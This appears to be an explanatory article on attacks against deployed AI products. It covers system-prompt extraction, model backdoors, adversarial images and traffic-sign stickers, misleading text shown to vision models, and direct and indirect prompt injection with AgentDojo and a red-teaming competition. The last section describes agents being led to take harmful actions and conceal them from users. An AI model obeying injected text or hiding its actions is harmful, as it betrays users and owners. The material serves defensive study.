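# Common security failures in deployed AI products: manipulated inputs, untrusted components and missing records

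## What an AI product is made of and where it can be attacked

An AI product is a machine-learning model together with the instructions, data, tools, software and accounts through which people use it. Examples include a chatbot on a bank's website and a coding assistant that edits files on a programmer's computer. These products have the same security problems as other software, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers, as well as some that come from the model. Their failures tend to take one of three forms: someone manipulates the text or images that go into the model, someone tampers with the data, model files or software used to build the product, or nobody keeps good enough records to notice that something went wrong.

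*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The parts of an AI system it lists include the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the wider software around it. In an invented example, an online shop for kitchen equipment runs a support assistant that reads customers' e-mail, searches a library of help documents and can issue refunds. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because the model also chooses and carries out actions through tools, the assistant is an agent.

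### One request from start to finish

A customer writes that a coffee grinder arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Before this message, the model receives the shop's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which describe the assistant's job and tone and the shop's refund policy. The shop's developers wrote them, perhaps from a supplier's template, and anyone who can edit the shop's configuration can change them. Outsiders can sometimes read them too. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, tells developers to assume that outsiders will discover the system prompt, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. They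 should keep passwords out of it and never rely on it as the only limit on what the product can do. For example, an instruction to cap refunds at 100 euros guides the model but does not prevent a refund of 900 euros.

The customer's message comes next. Anyone with the shop's address can send one under any name. The message may also contain text the customer did not write, such as a courier's quoted reply or an attached invoice.

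The assistant then searches the help library by comparing a numerical representation of the question with those of the stored passages, and adds the closest matches to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Staff wrote the returns policy and the manufacturer wrote the grinder's manual. If somebody once imported posts from a customer forum or old support conversations, then strangers also wrote part of the library, and the shop's staff may no longer remember that.

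Before the model runs, the software joins instructions, e-mail and passages into one long text, called the context. Most of the security problems start at this step. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model has no separate channels for data and instructions, so anyone who can write the data can try to give the model instructions. When the model follows text that it should treat as data, this is called prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

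The older security concept of a trust boundary applies here. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Data may cross the line after a check. For example, if a web form asks for an order number, the program can confirm that the entry has eight digits and matches a real order. A program violates the boundary when it puts trusted and untrusted data into the same structure, because programmers then lose track of what they have checked. A language model's context mixes the two by design, and a paragraph of English can't be checked by a test like counting digits. The shop wants the complaint about the grinder to influence the reply, and only the meaning of the words separates proper influence from improper.

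Once a model has taken in untrusted text, its output deserves no more trust than that text, so the product needs a second trust boundary between the model and whatever uses its output. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing the application so that attacker-controlled output can do little harm.

In the example, the output is a draft reply and a request for a refund, with an order number and an amount. The model produced both, but everyone who contributed to the context influenced them. How the surrounding software handles the output matters as much as what the output says. If the software inserts the reply into a web page or builds a command from it without checking it first, an attacker who can influence the text can use it to attack the page or the machine that runs the command.

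The refund request goes to a tool, which is ordinary software that contacts the shop's payment provider. The tool presents the shop's credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. The provider receives a valid request from a valid account and cannot tell whose words led to it. The tool then returns the result to the model as further context, and the model may make another request. Because tool results can contain text from outside the product, attackers can also use them to reach the model.

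The tool's capabilities depend on how much access the shop gave it. The principle of least privilege is to give a program or person only the access that the task needs. The support assistant would have read-only access to the library and a mail account that can answer the current customer but cannot forward the whole inbox. The refund tool would refund only that customer's orders, each once and for no more than the price paid. None of these limits depends on the model's judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises similar current advice from OWASP, which is to use fewer tools, fewer functions in each, and fewer permissions.

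Last, the software writes a log entry. Anyone with write access to the log can alter it. If the model wrote the entry's "reason for refund", the e-mail that influenced the refund may have influenced that explanation too.

### Where the parts come from

The shop wrote very little of this product. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. Someone can substitute or alter a part at each handover, and the buyer usually sees only the last handover.

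Training data has the longest supply chain. Developers of large models collect text from across the internet, so anyone who can publish a web page may have contributed. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) to make the best use of its computing budget, which is more text than any staff could read. Later stages of training use smaller collections of examples and ratings, which often come from many people and can also be tampered with.

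The shop may send requests to a model on a provider's servers, in which case the provider controls the model and can change it. Or the shop may download a file of parameters and run the model itself, in which case it relies on whoever trained the model, whoever uploaded the file and the site that hosts it. Many companies also adjust a downloaded model with their own examples, but this does not reliably remove backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have found backdoors that survived such adjustment and additional safety training.

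Conventional software surrounds the model: a package that parses e-mail, another that searches the library, a framework that assembles the context, and the packages these depend on. Connectors, which link the model to the mailbox and the payment provider, may come from outside companies or volunteers. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, notes that agents can also load third-party tools and prompt collections while they run, often without strong verification. A review of the product's components at launch would miss anything loaded this way.

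The shop's assistant needs a credential for the mailbox, one for payments and probably one for the model provider. These credentials belong to the shop, but copies of them spread. Sotiropoulos describes agents that reuse credentials left in their context, memory or tool responses and pass them to other agents that were never meant to have them.

Flaws in the conventional software have a well-established public record. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly disclosed flaw in a particular piece of software. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* traces the programme to 1999. The MITRE corporation maintains it with US government sponsorship, and MITRE and a network of authorised organisations assign the numbers. Usually the person who found the flaw requests a number and supplies a description with the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. The vendor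 can dispute it. The number gives everyone a common name for the flaw, and the vendor is responsible for repairing it.

People disagree about whether the CVE system suits AI models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts, poisoned training data and data leakage resemble vulnerabilities but do not meet the programme's definition, and that CVE numbers should go to the software around the model. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in the answer. But the programme's own AI working group leans the same way. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models, and it drafted guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive a number. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, treats the programme's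 readiness as an open question and sorts entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those that involve attacks on a model's behaviour.

A scanner that checks the shop's packages against the CVE list can find a known vulnerability in the e-mail parser, but it doesn't test how easily a well-written complaint can get the model to grant a refund.

### How a model differs from ordinary software

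If a rule in a conventional refund program is wrong, a programmer can find the line and correct it, but a language model has no such line. Its tendency to grant or refuse refunds depends on billions of parameters set during training, and further training to correct one response may change others that nobody was checking. Designers of modern cryptography can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

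A model's output also varies. Most products pick each next word partly at random, so the same e-mail can lead to a refusal one time and a refund the next. A developer can turn off most of the randomness, but a small change of wording may still change the result. A single refusal from a model is therefore much weaker evidence about the next case than a successful test of a conventional rule, so researchers report how often an attack works over many attempts.

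Attacks on an AI product can also be hard to notice. Ordinary software often stops or shows an error when it breaks, though it too can fail silently. A misled support assistant sends a polite reply and a correctly formatted refund, which the shop's accountant would see as one more refund among hundreds. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attacks through outside content often change a model's behaviour in subtle ways that may not be obvious to the user.

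### How NIST and OWASP sort the weaknesses

Two families of classification are widely used, and they serve different readers. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) is for people who study or test attacks. It first separates predictive systems, such as the spam filter in front of the shop's inbox, from generative ones, such as the assistant. It then classifies each attack by its stage (training or use), the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and what the attacker knows.

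In the shop example, a refund to a thief violates integrity, a leak of other customers' addresses violates privacy, and a flood of messages that ties up the assistant reduces availability. Attackers of generative systems can also have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the model to produce material that its owner has forbidden.

Working out what an attacker controls takes more thought. In the taxonomy's terms, a person who can only send the assistant messages has query access, and a person who can edit a help document has resource control. Others may control some of the training data or the model itself. A hostile e-mail from a customer is harder to classify. It is a direct attack if the customer counts as the assistant's user, but an indirect one if the user is the shop's support team, because the e-mail is then outside content. The shop has to decide whose orders the assistant should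 take before it can use this distinction.

An attacker may know anything from nothing about the system to everything, including which defences are in place. Testers assume a fully informed attacker to learn how a defence performs in the worst case. The taxonomy does not cover conventional attacks on the platform, such as stealing the payment key from a server.

OWASP publishes two ranked lists of security risks for people who build and defend products, and the shop needs both. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) replaced its 2025 list for language-model applications with a new edition, which it compiled with hundreds of experts and checked against thousands of real incidents. OWASP (2025) released the list for agents in December 2025 under a 2026 title, with input from more than 100 contributors. The agent list repeats much of the other list but adds risks from features that a simple chatbot lacks,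 namely tools, permissions of its own, memory that lasts between tasks and messages from other agents.

A high rank does not mean that an attack is common. Practitioners put prompt injection first on the language-model list for the third year running, yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count cannot confirm it, because injections that nobody noticed would also be missing from the database. The evidence is firmer for excessive agency, the risk from products with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need, which rose from sixth place to third. In a comment that OWASP published with the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that expert judgement and the incident record agree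 most clearly on this risk.

Neither list has a separate heading for missing records. Both cover things that go wrong in a product, and Sotiropoulos, who co-led the list for agents, places logging among the remedies. But the incident counts that now help set the rankings depend on logging.

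## Inputs altered to make image and other classifiers err

A classifier, such as the kitchen shop's spam filter, is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose the shop adds a second one that sorts customers' photographs of returned coffee grinders into cracked and intact. A customer with an intact grinder could change the colours of thousands of pixels in the photograph, each by too little to see, until the classifier labels the grinder as cracked. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

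The formal definition treats the attack as a search. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and δ (delta) the change. The loss L is a number that grows as the answer of the classifier f gets worse. The attacker looks for the change that does the most harm within a size limit ε (epsilon):

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An image x with a change δ added to it is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it wrongly. Researchers mostly measure the size of δ by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image, or its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps.

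The limit on how much an input may change is a proxy for whether a person would still classify it correctly. It lets researchers compare attacks, but real attackers have no reason to stay within it. For example, a sticker on a road sign changes a small area a lot, and drivers may take it for graffiti.

### Why small changes add up

A linear model, the simplest classifier, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers each of the others by 0.02, which on an image is about five of the 255 colour steps. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 together raise it by 2. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "cracked", a rise from −1 to 1 increases the classifier's confidence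 in that label from 27% to 73%.

Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.02, a hundredth as much, because its contributions to the score mostly cancel. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail when the input contains a change chosen to make it err.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributed these errors to the linear behaviour of neural networks, whereas earlier suggestions had blamed their high non-linearity. Linearity is probably not the full explanation for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly around a given input and found the opposite, with networks more non-linear in the attack direction than in random ones. Even so, invisible changes to a large number of inputs can add up to a large effect.

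In a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each input value. The attacker usually takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back whenever the changes exceed the limit. This requires a copy of the model, which researchers call white-box access. An attacker without a copy can prepare the image on a similar public model, but it may not work on the target. These failures account for much of the difference between laboratory results and results on products.

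### Training on altered examples

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ (theta) to make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training makes the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Training alternates between the attacker's problem, which is the maximum inside the brackets, and the developer's problem, which is the minimum outside them. For each batch of images, the training program searches for the most harmful change to each image, then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered images correctly.

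The search adds a lot of computation to training. If it takes ten steps, each adjustment needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that earlier work had found the method difficult at the scale of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and that training against ℓ∞ changes alone gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. The search also finds only an approximate maximum, so a model that withstands it may still fail against a better search.

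### How adaptive attacks became the standard test

Better searches for harmful changes defeated most of the other defences of the time. Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven worked by making the gradient unreliable or unusable. Some put the image through a processing step that has no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some used such long chains of calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or became extremely large. The standard attacks then failed to find harmful changes that still existed within the limit.

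The three researchers built an attack to get around each kind of obstacle. For example, some defences cleaned the image before classifying it. Because the cleaned image looked almost the same as the original, the researchers could calculate the gradient accurately enough by treating the cleaning step as if it did nothing. Their attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences, leaving accuracy on altered images between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh. A model protected by adversarial training, which did not depend on a spoiled gradient, still labelled 47% of altered images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

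An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. The 2018 papers had already claimed to resist such attacks, so the dispute was about how thoroughly they had tested this. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They also listed signs of a weak test. For instance, if an attacker may change the image without limit and still sometimes fails, the fault lies in the attack. Adaptive attacks have since become the standard test for defences, including those meant to protect language models from prompt injection.

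### A guarantee from random noise

A mathematical guarantee would prevent new attacks from defeating a defence, at least for changes up to a stated size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved one for a method that works with any classifier, however large. The method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ (sigma).

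Let p₁ be the probability of the most frequent answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The final answer cannot change as long as the ℓ2 size of the attacker's change stays below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, gives the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a given share of the bell curve lies. If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28. Their difference is 2.56, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

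The proof finds the worst case for the underlying classifier. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among classifiers that give the top answer on 90% of the original cloud, the worst for the defender has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier, the top answer's share falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ). With σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.3 would reduce the share from 90% to about 75%, and a change of size 0.64 would reduce it to 50%, where the answer could flip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

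A radius of 0.64 is small. It allows one colour value to change by 163 steps, or 1,000 values to change by about 5 steps each. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the change is less than half a step per value. The usual ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet, 4/255, allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to about 6, far beyond the guaranteed radius.

Certifying against larger changes requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. In the ImageNet tests, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and was both correct and certified against changes of size 0.5 for 49%. With the greater noise used for changes of size 3, the certified share was 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%.

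Most of the computation comes after training, each time someone wants a certificate. Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies of the image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Certifying one ImageNet image this way took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, while an answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Hardware has improved since 2019, but 100,000 runs per certified answer is still too many for a camera in a moving car.

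### What protection costs in accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, because developers could otherwise tune their defences to the fixed set. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 defended models on RobustBench's four main lists in July 2026. The table gives the most robust model on each list, with the best ordinary model for comparison.

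| Test and size limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the leading defended model gets more than a third of images wrong under attack. It also loses 12 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, which make up nearly all the traffic for most products. Part of that loss is due to older or smaller designs. Bunzel compared defended ImageNet models with ordinary ones of matching design and found an average loss of 8.5 points. The newest model on the lists dates from 2024, so the figures may understate what developers could achieve with current methods.

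### Altered traffic signs and commercial cars

The leaderboard's attacker edits the image file directly. Someone who uploads a photograph to claim a false refund can do the same, but someone who wants to mislead a car has to alter a physical object, and the alteration has to work across different distances, viewing angles and sunlight, and with an unknown camera. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. For years, most other tests used academic models.

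*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, tested published attacks that use stickers to stop a system from detecting a real sign. The team reproduced three attack methods and tried them on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Because carmakers do not publish their detection models, the team prepared the stickers on two public ones. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs (one did both), which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, and counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

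The stickers never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car. Overall, 6.67% of attempts succeeded. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when the attacks were transferred to models they had not been prepared on.

Wang and colleagues suspect that much of the gap arises because the cars remember signs they have seen. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once. When the team rescored printed attacks on academic models to account for this memory, the success rates of three hiding attacks fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and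 5%, even though the attacker had full access to the model. Fake signs did much better. When one method was prepared on one model and tried on others, it made a false sign appear in 64% of cases and hid a real one in 12%. The team did not try fake signs on the cars.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because every sticker failed against the one car without it, and the car that missed the stop signs had it. The sample is also small. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but they counted all sales of five brands and tested only one model from each of four.

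### Misleading words in front of a camera

Newer products pass camera images to a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words. Such a model can read text in an image, so an attacker can put a false statement or an instruction in view of the camera. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM in which misleading words in the picture reduced the accuracy of 99 such models by an average of 26%.

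Altered inputs can also change a system's decisions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put printed signs on an obstacle blocking a small robot car. The model GPT-4o produced an instruction to drive on for about 4% of test images without a sign and 88% with one. For InternVL, an openly available model, the share rose from 17% to 54%. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the risk of a collision and then gave the sign as the reason to proceed. The researchers used an automated search to choose the signs' wording and colours, and simpler signs often failed.

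Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested 12 models on more than 200 photographs taken with smart glasses, which might tell a blind user whether there are stairs ahead. On three of six tasks, including the one about stairs, printed text misled the largest Qwen model in every test case, while it misled Claude Haiku in at most 23% of cases on any task. Larger models were generally easier to mislead. The attack's success rate against the large Qwen model fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at two and a half metres. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the indoor scenes were fairly controlled.

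One filter finds text in the image and blurs any that a second model flags as suspicious. It cut the large Qwen model's failures on the stairs task from 100% to 15%. Li and colleagues call the filter a prototype that needs testing against more varied attacks. By the standard that took hold after 2018, it should be judged by how well it works against an attacker who knows about the filter and words the sign to get past it.

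*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with an explicit instruction from the user and an image that had conflicting text in one corner. The misleading text rarely changed the model's plan. GPT-5 never followed it, and GPT-4o did so in 8% of cases. But GPT-5 also followed only 3.7% of helpful notices, such as a warning not to alter a copyrighted picture, against 65% for GPT-4o. A model that ignores all signs is no safer on a road or in a workshop, where some signs are there to prevent accidents. Models probably followed misleading text much less often than in the other two studies because the text was plain and competed with the user's instruction. In those studies, researchers had selected the wording for effect and users mostly asked about the scene itself.

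Chang and colleagues had one model list the instructions visible in the scene and another judge whether to follow them. With this setup, six of the seven systems followed at least 90% of the helpful notices, and none followed more than 3.3% of the misleading ones. The seventh, DeepSeek, still missed most of the helpful notices.

The same team also tried invisible pixel changes, which they prepared with full access to a small Qwen model. The altered images produced the attacker's plan in up to 94% of misleading cases on that model, but in at most 1.3% of cases on GPT-4o.

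### Are such attacks rare in practice?

Product teams can arguably give this threat low priority. The most precise attacks need a copy of the model, and they often fail on a different one. Physical attacks also need someone at the scene, who could hide a stop sign from drivers more simply by putting a bag over it. Wang and his co-authors conclude that existing hiding attacks are unlikely to directly affect commercial sign recognition in general. The failures in all these studies occurred in the researchers' own tests.

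But in the same study, one car's stop-sign function failed every time in two set-ups. The average across cars means little to that car's owner, and the published paper does not name the car. The difficulties also vary by product. An attacker using written signs needs a printer but no access to the model. A customer cheating the shop for a refund does not even need a printer, because the customer controls every pixel of the upload. If the shop adapted a public model, the customer can prepare the photograph on the original. The shortage of known cases is also weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because altered photographs, like prompt injections, can go unnoticed.

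The evidence suggests that attacks that hide traffic signs from a classifier are rare, at least with the methods published so far. The evidence that attacks are rare is much weaker for products that read text through a camera or accept uploaded images. A team responsible for such a product would do better to assume that some altered inputs will succeed. For example, a shop that buys grinders based on uploaded photos would do better to have a person look at an expensive one before paying for it.

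## Prompt injection: when a model obeys text it was meant to read

A customer may be able to get an undeserved refund by sending an e-mail with a sentence that looks like an order from the shop. If the support assistant carries out that order instead of treating it as part of a complaint, the e-mail has worked as a prompt injection.

### How a sentence in an e-mail becomes an instruction

Before the model can process the context, software cuts it into one long sequence of tokens and replaces each token with a number. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. If s is the system prompt, e the e-mail and d the retrieved passages, the probability of a reply made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on is

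P(reply) = P(y₁ | s, e, d) × P(y₂ | s, e, d, y₁) × …

The bar means "given". Everything to the right of the bar can affect the next token, and nothing in the formula gives the system prompt s priority over the e-mail e. So an instruction in the e-mail can make the model more likely to write a reply that carries it out, just as an instruction in the system prompt can. If the reply is a request to a tool, the surrounding software executes it.

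Developers use special tokens to mark where the system prompt ends and where a user's message or a tool result begins. They also train the model to follow the system prompt over instructions that appear in data. The model learns this convention, but nothing enforces it. In an ordinary computer, the processor stops a program that tries to write to protected memory, whatever the program contains. The special tokens, by contrast, are only more input to the model's calculation, and text elsewhere in the sequence can outweigh them. Newer models still work this way. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to OWASP, told a security conference in June 2026 that no reliable mechanism enforces different levels of privilege for system prompts, user questions and retrieved content.

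In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a user asked GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction, and GPT-3 followed it instead of translating it. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison discussed the examples in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) and named the attack, but he had no remedy. Four days after that, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) contrasted it with SQL injection, which web developers know how to prevent. The AI Incident Database (2022), a public catalogue of AI failures, includes an early case in which people hijacked a Twitter bot built on GPT-3.

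### Who attacks whom

In a direct prompt injection, the user attacks the product's owner, for example by typing into the shop's chat window that the refund limit no longer applies. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user or the owner through content that the product fetches. The user may have asked an innocent question. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising this distinction (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

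In jailbreaking, a user tries to make a model break its developer's safety rules, such as a ban on writing malicious software. This requires no outside content, and the people harmed may have nothing to do with the product.

The same technique can serve as a jailbreak or an indirect injection. Coding agents read certain instruction files at the start of every session and treat them as authoritative. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker pasted hacking instructions into such a file once, and the attacker's own agent followed them in every later session. This was a jailbreak, because the attacker was also the user. It would have been an indirect injection if a programmer had unknowingly downloaded the file with somebody else's project.

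One recent case combines the two. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a package called Haiou, found by researchers, that jailbreaks OpenAI's coding agent Codex and changes its trusted instructions so that it advertises an outside company's AI service. The researchers call this behaviour "prompt adware" (Check Point, *Prompt Adware*, 2026). People who install Haiou to get around OpenAI's rules become targets of whoever made it.

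Indirect injections can arrive through anything the product reads. On a web page, the injected text may be in comments or metadata that browsers don't display, in letters too small or pale to see, or in an ordinary visible sentence. In an e-mail, it may be in the body or an attachment. In a code repository, it may be in a comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. Tool results can also carry injections, because they often contain fields that strangers fill in, such as product reviews. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots can encounter injections in advertisements and sidebars, and a model that accepts photographs can read one on a printed sign.

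Products often convert a web page to plain text before the model sees it. This can put a hidden sentence next to the visible ones and remove the clues that it was hidden. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on injections and found that they complied less often when the input kept the page's structure.

### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

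Suppose the shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname, and the program pastes whatever they type into a database command. Someone who types part of a command instead of a surname can change what the database does. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in place of the surname, and the database works out what the command means before it fills in the blank. The database can then only compare the typed text with stored surnames, even if that text contains a complete command.

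Vassilev and colleagues use SQL injection to explain prompt injection, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous. The centre published David C's article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. David C argues that a database processes commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. A developer can never declare the e-mail to be data and be certain that the model will treat it that way. Developers use training, labels around the data and filters for suspicious text to try to add a distinction that the technology does not have. David C therefore thinks that they may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

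The article prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. The shop's assistant can issue refunds and a stranger can't, so the stranger tries to get the assistant to issue one. Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C describes language models as "inherently confusable". Owners should limit what a successful attack can do, and if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

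This argument concerns guarantees, not how often attacks succeed. A model could resist nearly every attack and still have no mechanism that rules out the next one succeeding. The argument is also about current models. A future design might process data separately from instructions, but it would still have to let a customer's complaint influence the reply.

Two of the largest developers, Google and OpenAI, have taken similar positions. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that a company can't solve the problem once and move on. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

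### How AgentDojo measures success

Measuring how often attacks work requires a test with an exact definition of success. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one that is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports AgentDojo results for 13 models. The test simulates four settings: an office with e-mail, a calendar and files; a workplace chat; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attack text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an e-mail.

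The original version paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 test cases. The office had 40 tasks and 6 goals, the chat 21 and 5, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9. There are now more than 900 test cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, a short program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the bill was paid and whether any money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that misled the agent might also mislead the judge. They report three measures:

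- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.

A low attack success rate means little by itself, because a program that did nothing would score 0%. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence gives the attacker nothing, but it also fails the user. An agent that pays both the bill and the attacker fails the user too, and the attack succeeds.

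A model can also appear to resist an injection because it is not capable enough to carry it out. In the 2024 tests, no model completed two thirds of the tasks even when there was no attack, and the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often followed the injection but failed at the attacker's task. To help distinguish inability from resistance, AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request and check whether the agent can achieve it.

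The attacks supplied with AgentDojo in 2024 were generic, and developers have had two years to train against them. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

People who can revise their attacks after failing are a harder test. The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, and Dziemian and colleagues analysed the results. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored the competition, and employees of several developers helped write the paper.

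The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, an agent was using tools, editing code or operating a screen, and the attacker controlled one piece of outside content. In most scenarios, the attacker had to get the agent to take a particular harmful action and omit it from the final answer to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

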